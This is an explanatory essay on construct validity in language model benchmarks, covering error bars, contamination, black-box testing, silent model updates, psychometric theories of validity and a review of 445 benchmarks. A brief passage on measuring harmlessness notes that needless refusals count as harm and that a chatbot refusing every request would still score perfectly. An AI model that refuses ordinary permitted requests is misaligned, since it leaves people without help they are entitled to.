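# Construct validity in language model evaluation: what a benchmark score measures

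## What a score says and what it leaves open

In language model research, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and researchers run the same benchmark on many models and compare the results. An item is usually a question, sometimes with answer options, and an answer key gives the correct response to each one. The scoring rule defines what counts as a match with the key, and accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the model gives a short answer and a program checks whether it matches the key exactly.

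GSM8K's word problems are meant to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning", according to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), and few people care about the problems themselves. Reasoning is a construct, which is a capability or trait that a test claims to measure and that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. Anyone with the answer key can calculate accuracy, but establishing validity takes argument and experiment, and researchers often skip that work. Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they often report benchmark results as if these were the same thing as general capabilities.

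### Nine hundred out of a thousand

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few facts about who works on which day and offers four conclusions, one of which follows from the facts. A model that picks the right conclusion 900 times has an accuracy of 90%.

Random guessing would get about 250 of the 1,000 four-option puzzles right. This chance level of 25% depends on the format. It is 50% for true/false questions and close to zero when the model has to write out a number. If the model knew some of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest, a score of 900 would mean it knew about 867 and guessed 33 correctly. But blind guessing is a crude assumption, because a model that can rule out two wrong options from their wording alone will get about half the puzzles right without reading the facts.

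How precise is the 90%? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar items. For items that are either right or wrong, the standard error of the accuracy p on n items is then

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

or about 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from 88.1% to 91.9%. A rival model with 915 correct answers would lead by 1.5 points, and if one knows only the two totals, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Comparing the two models item by item usually gives a sharper answer, because models tend to find the same items hard.

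The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Reading tests often break this assumption by asking many questions about one passage. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error for Anthropic's models rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points once the calculation accounted for this grouping. The same threefold increase would widen the interval for the puzzles to roughly 84% to 96%.

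This standard error includes two kinds of noise, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because the same model can answer the same question differently each time, and data noise arises because another equally good set of questions could be easier or harder. A model that solves the same 900 puzzles on every run has only data noise, while a model with a 90% chance of solving each puzzle has only prediction noise. Both have a standard error of 0.95 points, and a single run is not enough to distinguish them.

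Which kind of noise matters depends on the question. For a driving theory test with a published list of questions, Wang notes, only prediction noise matters, because nobody needs to generalize beyond the list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction in a February 2026 publication, which NIST's *New Report* summarizes. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own items, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar items. The uncertainty interval for generalized accuracy is wider, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

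So the interval from 88.1% to 91.9% applies only to puzzles similar to these, and even then it assumes they were drawn at random. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items. They give the example of questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict performance on larger numbers, however many questions were included.

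### From the score to "the model reasons well"

Suppose someone concludes from the score that the model reasons well and could check contracts for clauses that contradict each other. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write this kind of inference in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with further assumptions A. Philosophers disagree about whether validity belongs to the test or to the interpretation of its scores, but on either view somebody has to defend the assumptions. The contract claim requires defending three inferences.

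A score on these items can also be used to infer how well the model solves short four-option puzzles of this kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this a generalization inference and list conditions that are sufficient for it: the evaluation data are independent of the model, the items are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The standard error accounts only for the number of items. If the puzzles or close copies of them were in the model's training data (contamination), the evaluation data are not independent of the model, and the interval, however narrow, does not estimate the model's accuracy on new puzzles.

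Freiesleben and Zezulka use the term conceptualization for the step from claiming that a model solves the puzzles to claiming that it can reason. To justify this step, researchers have to say what reasoning includes, show that the puzzles require it, and show that nothing else produces the right answers. Adding more puzzles of the same kind would not help. If the correct conclusion tends to be the longest of the four, a model can score well by choosing the longest. Length would then be a shortcut, a feature that lets a model predict the correct answer without the capability the benchmark is meant to test.

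A model that shows a capability on a test may not show it in use outside the test. Contracts, for example, can run to eighty pages, use defined terms, and don't come with four answer options. A model might reason well over five facts but lose track of five hundred. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evidence of validity in one context does not automatically carry over to another, and that evaluators must re-examine an instrument each time they use it in a new context.

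Some claims based on a benchmark score need less evidence than others. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two claims about a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately. One is that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. The other is that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. The textbook claim is easier to support because it concerns something directly measurable, the Olympiad problems already use related techniques, and anyone who doubts it can test the system on the textbook's questions. The reasoning claim is much broader and needs correspondingly more evidence. Weak evidence for the reasoning claim doesn't undermine the textbook claim, so it often makes more sense to narrow a claim than to discard the benchmark.

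### Accuracy, reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. It is easy to confuse with accuracy and validity, but a measurement can have some of these properties and lack others, in most combinations. The examples in the table are invented.

| Accuracy | Reliability | Validity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Strong | A model scores 95% on two-digit addition in every run and does equally well on freshly generated sums in other formats. |
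| Low | High | Strong | A model scores 5% on multiplying eight-digit numbers in every run and fails the same products however the question is put. |
| High | High | Weak | A model scores 90% on the logic puzzles in every run because it memorized the answer key in training. |
| Low | High | Weak | A model solves the puzzles but writes "Tuesday" where the scoring rule accepts only a letter, and scores near zero every time. |
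| High | Low | Weak | A model gets 18, 12 and 16 out of 20 on three runs of a short test, and its developer reports the 18. |
| Low | Low | Weak | A model scores 35% while a faulty server garbles some of its replies, and 70% the next day. |

A score with low reliability can't have strong validity, because a number that varies by chance is poor evidence of anything stable. Averaging over many runs can fix that, but it doesn't help when a model consistently scores 90% because it has memorized the answer key.

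A model that can solve a benchmark's problems may still score low because it struggles with the answer format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a structured output format, which can itself be hard for a model to produce.

A total score can also stay steady across runs while the individual answers change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. Each task is run several times, and consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. Two agents can both have 50% accuracy, but one that always solves the same half of the tasks has a consistency of 1, while one that solves every task half of the time has a consistency of 0. (The paper's "reliability" is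 broader than the one used here because it also includes robustness to changed conditions and how well an agent predicts its own failures.) Across 15 models, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), one strong agent that operated a computer through the ordinary user interface succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but in all ten on only about 36%.

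### What an outsider can see

Most people who test commercial models have black-box access. They can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with answer probabilities, but they cannot see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal states. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access more narrowly and classes answer probabilities as "grey-box" access, but the label matters less than what a researcher can detect with each level of access.

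A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Suppose it gives option B a probability of 0.60 and option C 0.30 on a puzzle. A researcher deletes one of the puzzle's facts, and the probabilities move to 0.45 and 0.42. If the researcher can see only the text, and the model is set to always pick the most likely token, the output is B both times and the deletion seems to have had no effect. A researcher who can see the probabilities needs only one request per version to find that B's probability fell by 15 points.

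Repeated sampling lies in between. The researcher asks the same question many times, sampling tokens according to the model's probabilities, and counts how often B comes up. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this method, with up to 16 samples per input, to estimate probabilities that an interface doesn't provide. Small samples give rough estimates. With 16 answers to each version of the puzzle, the standard error of the difference is about 17 points, which is larger than the drop. With 100 answers to each, it falls to about 7 points, but testing a thousand puzzles in two versions then takes 200,000 requests.

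Turning off the randomness takes less compute, but Miller advises against using it to reduce noise because it can change the score itself. In one of Miller's examples, a model takes a true/false test, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions between 1/3 and 1. Its expected accuracy is 67% with ordinary sampling and 75% when it always gives its likelier answer.

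Token probabilities are often unavailable. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues requested them from every model endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that replied, 164 (23%) returned probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, returned usable probabilities, while the other closed models tested rejected the request or returned nothing usable. Probabilities, when available, are simplest to use if the model answers immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final letter depends on that reasoning, which will differ from run to run.

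None of these levels of access shows why the model chose B. It may have combined the facts, recalled the puzzle from training, or picked the longest option, and the output would be the same. Written reasoning, where the provider shows it, is itself output that needs checking. A researcher with the weights could look for the cause inside the model, but an outsider has to find an input on which these explanations predict different answers. If the facts are removed, for example, a model that had been combining them should fall towards chance, while one that picks the longest option should keep its score. Deleting single words is a finer version of the same test. This approach is limited because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs, so the results are sensitive to the evaluator's techniques.

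### When the model changes between two runs

All such comparisons assume that the same model answered both versions of the question. For a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, outsiders have to trust that this is true. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists what a provider can change without notice. The provider can retrain the weights, or store them at lower numerical precision to save money. Without changing the weights, it can also change the system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), the safety filters, or the routing that determines which model handles a request.

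A model's name only partly identifies the system behind it. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or versioned names, but some names are aliases that move to newer models. For example, the name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the system behind it went through ten documented releases. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they access is the one in the provider's published evaluations. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 28 reseller endpoints on six platforms and found 7 statistically inconsistent with the model they were supposed to serve.

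To measure how often hosted models change, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities of the first token in the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because servers process requests in batches and spread them over different chips, so the team flagged only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable. No provider confirmed any of the changes, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

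Some changes to a deployed model's behavior are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to the wrong type of server and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated changes to Anthropic's coding tool, each on its own schedule, caused six weeks of complaints in spring 2026. A benchmark run in either period could have recorded a lower score for reasons unrelated to the model's capabilities.

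A researcher can reduce the effect of server changes on the comparison by alternating original and altered items within one session, so that a change affects both, and by rerunning some of the original items at the end. If the weights are public, the researcher can run the model on their own machines and not depend on the provider.

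## What it means for a test to measure a capability

Psychologists cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so when they publish a test of either, they have to explain why the scores measure it. Since the 1950s, the field has produced three influential accounts of what makes such an explanation succeed. They differ on what validity is, and therefore on what a researcher has to show before saying that a benchmark measures reasoning.

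Suppose someone stores the hypothetical benchmark's 1,000 logic puzzles and their correct answers in a lookup table. A short program compares each incoming puzzle with the table and prints the stored answer if the text is identical. Otherwise, it picks one of the four options at random. The program scores 100% on the benchmark in every run, but hardly anyone would say that it reasons.

### A place in a network of relations

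The term "construct validity" comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what developers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They start with tests that can be checked against an obvious standard. For example, an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks only needs the scores to predict something about their work. A test of anxiety has no such standard. A psychiatrist's rating also needs validation, because it rests on another fallible sample of the patient's behavior.

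Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct by the laws in which it occurs, and called the system of laws a nomological network. A law can link observable quantities to each other, constructs to observable quantities, or constructs to other constructs, and it can be statistical rather than deterministic. Some of the laws must involve observable quantities, because otherwise no result could count against the theory.

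In their example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. But if the test's developer claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. More results can help decide between these interpretations. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results support the developer's claim, because anxiety explains them and ambition does not.

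A network for reasoning would include other reasoning tests and puzzles written after the file was compiled. The lookup table does badly on all of them. If a puzzle generator draws five facts from a pool of 200, it can produce about 2.5 billion different sets, so the file will almost never contain a new puzzle and the program will score about 25%.

However, the relations in such a network are mostly correlations across many test-takers, and a single unusual test-taker may barely change them. For example, if the puzzle scores of 99 models correlate 0.80 with those on a second reasoning test, adding a lookup table that scores two standard deviations above average on the puzzles and two below on the second test lowers the correlation only to 0.73. The benchmark may measure reasoning well in the 99 models, but that doesn't justify interpreting the lookup table's score the same way.

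A larger lookup table is harder to rule out. If it contains the answers to every test in the network, the program scores as well as an excellent reasoner for as long as the tests stay the same. Ruling it out takes other kinds of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl allow for, such as studies of how people arrive at their answers and experiments that change the instructions or the test-taker. They also say that a test can still be a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, but that it is a poor test if coaching improves only the scores. The same question arises when a developer trains a model on puzzles that resemble a benchmark and the model's score goes up.

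### Support for an interpretation and a use

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, held that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they base on them. He thought it made no sense to call a test valid in itself, because a score depends on the items, the people who answer them and the setting. His *Validity* (1987) named two functions of testing, interpretation and use, and two bases for justifying a test, evidence and consequences. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) described validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on scores.

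In a 2013 paper, Kane turned this view into a procedure. The evaluator writes out the argument that leads from the test responses to the conclusion, including every inference and assumption, and then judges whether it is coherent, complete and plausible. Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula M ∧ A → I expresses the same idea compactly. Broad claims need more support than narrow ones, but Kane notes that they tend to be more useful.

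Under this procedure, the lookup table's 100% supports the claim that the program will answer these 1,000 puzzles correctly, and someone who needs only those answers can rely on it. The claim that it solves puzzles of this kind also assumes that it would do as well on new puzzles, and testing it on a few dozen would show that it doesn't. The claim that it could check contracts for contradictions needs further assumptions. Acting on that claim would do damage, because the program would miss most of the contradictions, and Kane counts the consequences of a use when evaluating it.

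Kane also evaluates interpretations and uses separately. A model might reason well about contracts and still be the wrong choice for a law firm because it sends confidential text to an outside server. Evidence that the model reasons well is therefore not enough to justify using it, and rejecting it over confidentiality does not cast doubt on its reasoning.

American testing organizations have largely adopted this approach. The joint *Standards* of three professional associations define validity as how well theory and evidence justify reading a test's scores in a particular way for a particular purpose. Shepard (2016) quotes this definition in *Evaluating test validity*, calls it a consensus definition, and considers it progress that it treats interpretation and use as a single idea.

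### A cause of the scores

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) departs from this consensus and proposes a simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and differences in temperature make the mercury expand or contract. It met them before physicists could explain heat. Under this definition, validity doesn't depend on the quality of the evidence for it, so a test can be valid even if nobody has shown that it is.

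The lookup table's score comes from the number of puzzles in its file, not from reasoning. If someone deletes 100 of the 1,000 entries, the program has to guess on those puzzles and its expected score falls to 92.5%. Across a collection of such programs with files of different sizes, the benchmark would measure storage rather well. In a mixed group of lookup tables and models that work the puzzles out, the scores would vary for two different reasons, and no one could tell from a score which one applied. The larger table's scores don't come from reasoning either, because it stores the answers to every test in the network, however well those scores fit the expected correlations.

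Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation research should study the processes through which an attribute affects test scores, rather than the attribute's relations to other attributes. This is hard for anyone with black-box access to a model, who can study those processes only indirectly, by changing the input.

### Kinds of evidence

Early writers on testing described several separate kinds of validity. Messick and most later theorists treat them as different sources of evidence about one question, but the old names remain in use.

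Content validity is how well a test's items represent the domain they are drawn from. Cronbach and Meehl say the developer should define the full set of possible items and sample from it systematically. If all 1,000 puzzles in a reasoning benchmark are about work schedules, they may represent scheduling puzzles well but be a poor sample of reasoning problems in general.

Criterion validity is the degree to which scores match some outside result that people care about. Psychologists call it predictive if the result comes later and concurrent if both measurements happen at about the same time. For the puzzles, a researcher could check whether models with higher scores also find more contradictions in a set of real contracts.

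A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same construct or a closely related one. It has discriminant validity if its scores don't agree strongly with those from tests of things that ought to be different. Wallach and colleagues mention that scores on some mathematics benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data. This counts against the benchmarks' discriminant validity, because that frequency should have nothing to do with mathematical reasoning. Their list of evidence also includes face validity (whether a test looks reasonable to people who examine it) and hypothesis validity (whether its results confirm what people already know about the construct).

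Such correlations can put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, which they define as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40² = 16% of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is 0.60² = 36%. This limit is tentative because the test might overlap with some part of the laboratory problem that doesn't require creativity. Together, these limits put the share between 36% and 84%.

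### Too narrow and too broad

Messick names two basic faults in a test. Construct underrepresentation means the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means the test is too broad, so scores also vary for reasons unconnected with the construct. A test can have both faults. For example, the work-schedule puzzles would have both if the longest option were usually correct.

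Irrelevant variance can push scores down or up. A history test in difficult English gives poor readers scores that understate their knowledge of history, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. The model that loses points for writing "Tuesday" instead of a letter is another example. Construct-irrelevant easiness occurs when clues in the format give the answer away or when a test-taker is already familiar with the specific test material. One of Messick's examples is a sight-reading test in which a musician gets a piece they have practiced many times. The lookup table is an extreme case, and a model that saw some of the puzzles in training is a milder one.

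People can disagree about whether a source of variance is irrelevant. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers include it in a broader construct they call "mathematical power". Whether a benchmark should mark down a correct proof for being unreadable depends on which of these constructs it is meant to measure.

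### Freiesleben's argument for the network

Benchmark developers now claim to measure reasoning, morality and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe or want). In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) asks which account of validity suits such claims and chooses Cronbach and Meehl's, largely by ruling out the alternatives.

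People who hear that a colleague is a sharp reasoner expect that colleague to cope with complicated legal cases and probably to have a good memory. They carry these expectations over to language models. A reasoning benchmark therefore needs a worked-out theory of what reasoning is and which other abilities go along with it.

Freiesleben's next premise is that no one can currently show that reasoning exists inside a model as an attribute that produces its scores, as the causal account requires. The burden of proof falls on whoever asserts that it does. The most promising source of proof is interpretability research, which looks for the mechanisms inside a model that produce its behavior. So far this research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as the location of Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. Freiesleben considers these results partial support, but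 wants a robust mapping between internal structures and complex capabilities before accepting that reasoning exists in a model in the sense the causal account requires.

A defender of the causal account could stop trying to measure capabilities in models and reserve capability terms for humans. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, since these terms help people describe and predict what models do, whatever happens inside them. The defender could instead define a capability as the corresponding behavior, but success on theory-of-mind tasks does not cause success on reasoning tasks, even if the two are correlated. Without causes, this definition leaves only a pattern of statistical relations, which the network account already offers.

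The objection to Messick and Kane is that they explain how to defend an inference from a score but offer little help in working out what the construct is. They also include so many ethical and practical considerations that it is hard to say where anyone has established validity. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need to be based on a nomological network. Freiesleben notes that recent frameworks for machine learning mostly follow Messick and Kane, but either deal with narrower constructs, as Freiesleben and Zezulka do, or bring in nomological networks for complex ones, as *Measurement to Meaning* does.

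Psychologists have trouble testing the same people on many constructs, but it is easy to run many benchmarks on the same model. Nomological networks for models could therefore be much richer than those for humans.

Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities. Its bottom level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Its middle level contains broad capabilities, such as reasoning, and its top level is a general factor that accounts for the correlations between capabilities. Researchers would write a benchmark for each task and combine the results into a weighted reasoning score. They would then check across many models whether this score correlates with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence, as theory predicts.

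Freiesleben makes a fairly modest case against Messick and Kane, agreeing that their approach becomes useful once researchers have a theory of the construct and want to discuss legal or ethical uses. Freiesleben's case against the causal account is less secure. It shows that researchers cannot yet establish that a reasoning attribute exists in a model, but Borsboom and colleagues were defining what must be true for a test to measure something, and that can be true even if nobody has established it. A causal theorist can coherently answer that nobody yet knows whether reasoning benchmarks are valid, though that answer is inconvenient for people who publish benchmarks.

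### Are correlations enough?

Borsboom and colleagues deny that agreement with a network could amount to validity. They write, in a line that Freiesleben quotes, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Suppose models with more training get better at both reasoning and spelling. Spelling scores would then correlate with reasoning scores, perhaps very strongly, but a spelling test would still not measure reasoning. Correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. If the models all reason equally well, a perfect reasoning test would give them all the same score, and those scores would not correlate with anything.

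Freiesleben replies that if capabilities are real causes, they will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. If no such causes exist, the agreement still gives some justification for describing models in the terms of human psychology.

The claim about necessity needs a qualification that Cronbach and Meehl had already supplied. Two tests of the same construct can have a low correlation if a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. For example, a tendency to write long answers might earn points on one reasoning benchmark and lose them on another.

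If no real causes exist, the disagreement is deeper. A lookup table with the answers to every test fits the network perfectly. Someone who thinks coherence is enough is partly justified in saying that the table reasons, at least until a new test breaks the pattern. A causal theorist would say that it never reasoned, and most people would probably agree.

A related objection is that several attributes might fit a network's description of a construct, so the network doesn't identify a single one. Borsboom and colleagues doubted that networks could identify a single attribute for more than a few of psychology's theoretical terms, if any. Freiesleben responds that psychology's networks have been too simple and that benchmarking can supply richer ones. But extra benchmarks help only where the competing explanations predict different scores. For example, "this model reasons well" and "this model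 has seen a lot of similar text" could predict nearly the same ranking on a hundred public benchmarks, while one set of unfamiliar puzzles might distinguish them.

### When test and theory conflict

Cronbach and Meehl write that if two tests of the same construct fail to correlate as the network implies, one cannot tell from this alone whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the formulation of the construct. A prediction follows from a theory together with assumptions about the measurement, so when it fails, either the theory or the assumptions could be wrong. Philosophers call this general difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem.

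Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, although in humans the two go together. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because the methods for designing them are still immature. The alternative is to revise the network, which changes what "reasoning" means. Two researchers with different networks are then using the same word for different concepts.

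It is reasonable to suspect the benchmarks first when results don't fit the theory, but the theory was developed for humans. If every mismatch counts against the test, no result could ever show that models are organized differently. A weak relation between reasoning and working memory might be a fact about models rather than a flaw in the benchmarks. A person who reasons through a long problem has to keep the intermediate results in mind, whereas a language model can write them down and refer back to them.

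Cronbach and Meehl describe how such a conflict can lead to a better theory. An investigator begins with a vague idea of intellect and seven subtests. Four of them, including vocabulary and arithmetic, correlate with each other, while the other three, including reaction time, don't. The investigator decides that intelligence is the manipulation of words, and further findings about people with low scores seem to confirm it. Then a block-arranging test, with instructions given in mime, proves to be closely related to the factor the four subtests share. The verbal theory now looks doubtful, so the investigator has to revise the construct again.

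### From "harmlessness" to a number

Some of these conflicts are easier to resolve if researchers write down what a construct means before they build the test. Wallach and colleagues propose a four-level framework for this, adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The background concept is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which explains how the concept connects to observable things. The measurement instruments are the procedures and materials that produce the numbers, such as classifiers, guidelines for human raters and scoring rules. The measurements are the numbers themselves.

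Harmlessness in a chatbot, for example, is a contested background concept. It might mean refusing to help with violence, avoiding insults, giving no dangerous medical advice, or not encouraging dependence. Some people would add that needless refusals are harmful too, such as refusing to tell someone the safe dose of a common painkiller.

A developer might narrow harmlessness down to one systematized concept: a chatbot is harmless to the extent that it does not give usable instructions when someone asks how to injure another person. The instruments could be 500 such requests, a guide for raters on what counts as usable, and a rule that the score is the share of replies without usable instructions. If 490 replies have none, the measurement is 98%.

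People can object to this 98% in two ways. A doctor may say that the definition ignores needless refusals, so a chatbot that refuses every request would get a perfect score. That is an objection to the concept, and better raters would not resolve it. Someone else may find that the raters passed every reply that began with an apology, including some that went on to give instructions. The definition may then be fine, but the instrument is flawed. Wallach and colleagues call the first kind of debate conceptual and the second operational. They want to keep the two separate partly so that people without technical training, including those whom a system might harm, can take part in the conceptual debates.

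The separation also helps with the Duhem–Quine problem. If two instruments for measuring harmlessness are based on the same systematized concept but give different results, at least one of them is probably at fault. If they are based on different definitions, the disagreement may come from the definitions, the instruments, or both. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about aggressiveness. If one psychologist takes it to mean physical assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't.

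Wallach and colleagues find that machine learning researchers often go directly from the background concept to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, give only general definitions of a stereotype. Both relied on paid online workers, who had to use their own understanding of the term and could disagree about whether a factually true generalization counts as a stereotype.

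People sometimes treat a test's score as if it were the concept the test is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that scores hateful and toxic language with an automated service called Perspective API, became an accepted standard for classifying toxicity despite its known limitations and biases. A developer who reports low toxicity on this benchmark is reporting low scores from Perspective API.

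Measuring a concept can also have unintended effects. Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. They warn that a company might use the measurements to suppress such text, and could then block replies to members of those groups who want help writing about their own experiences.

### Human tests for language models

Psychologists have spent a century developing and checking tests of intelligence, memory and personality. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) oppose giving these tests to language models. Wallach and colleagues also warn against naively transferring tests designed for humans, but they recommend the social sciences' general approach to measurement.

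Freiesleben is more favorable to human psychology and wants to keep the theory behind its tests, arguing that the theory is well supported and keeps words like "reasoning" close to their ordinary meaning. Freiesleben does not defend simply reusing the tests, however. Established intelligence tests such as the Wechsler scales can guide benchmark design, but several conditions for validity depend on who takes the test, and contamination can violate one of them.

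Even a new test item, which rules out memorized answers, can measure something different in a model than in a person. In a digit-span test, a person hears a series of digits and repeats it from memory. If someone types the digits into a chatbot, they remain in the text the model processes when it answers, so a perfect score may show little more than an ability to copy.

The evidence that supports human tests is about humans. According to Cronbach and Meehl, developers originally chose items for intelligence tests partly because older children did better on them, and people first valued Binet's scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments of their pupils. Language models don't grow up or have schoolteachers, so researchers would have to collect comparable evidence for them from scratch.

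Freiesleben's point about ordinary meaning can also be an argument against using human constructs. People who read that a model reasons well will expect it to have the other abilities that accompany reasoning in humans, even if no one has tested for them. Using the human theory does make it possible to run those tests, which is an advantage over a benchmark with no theory behind it.

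## How benchmark authors justify their claims

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to find out how their authors justify what they claim to measure.

### How the review worked

The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three in machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three in natural language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search kept the 2,189 papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". The team then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers that did not introduce a benchmark or that dealt with audio or video, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers reviewed these and kept 445.

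To check the automated step, the team sorted 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. GPT-4o mini had kept eight of the nine relevant ones. At that rate, the review missed about one eligible benchmark in nine, though nine papers are too few for a precise estimate.

For each benchmark, a reviewer filled in a codebook, a fixed list of questions about the phenomenon (the team's word for a construct), the task, the scoring and the authors' claims. The questions included whether the paper explicitly defines the phenomenon, where the items come from and whether the authors compare models with people.

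Most papers had only one main reviewer, but two people independently coded a random sample of 46. On average, they gave the same answer 68.1% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, so the team also calculated a kappa statistic for each question,

κ = (P − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k),

where P is the observed agreement and k is the number of possible answers. It is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as people picking answers at random, and 1 if they always agree. The mean over 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate.

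This average covers a wide range. Reviewers mostly agreed on whether a paper included a human baseline (0.610), but hardly at all on whether it defined its phenomenon (0.073). They gave the same yes/no answer to the second question for only 54% of papers. Two people who each said yes at random 78% of the time, the overall rate in the review, would agree on about 66%. The sample is small, so the shortfall could be due to chance, but the reviewers showed little sign of sharing a standard for what counts as a definition.

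### What the figures mean for someone reading a score

The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers define what they measure, but they agreed poorly with one another, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. Readers of the remaining papers must infer the construct from the benchmark's name and items, and cannot tell whether a missing topic was overlooked or was never part of the construct.

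Of the definitions, 47.8% are contested, meaning that other researchers use the same term differently. Benchmarks for "harmlessness" are often in this group. The paper's appendix gives slightly different numbers, with 225 phenomena contested and 203 widely agreed, so the share can only be given as "about half". A definition can be good even if it is contested, but two benchmarks for "reasoning" may then rank the same models differently without either being wrong. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), states that around half of the benchmarks measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. This goes further than the paper, because a contested definition can still be clear.

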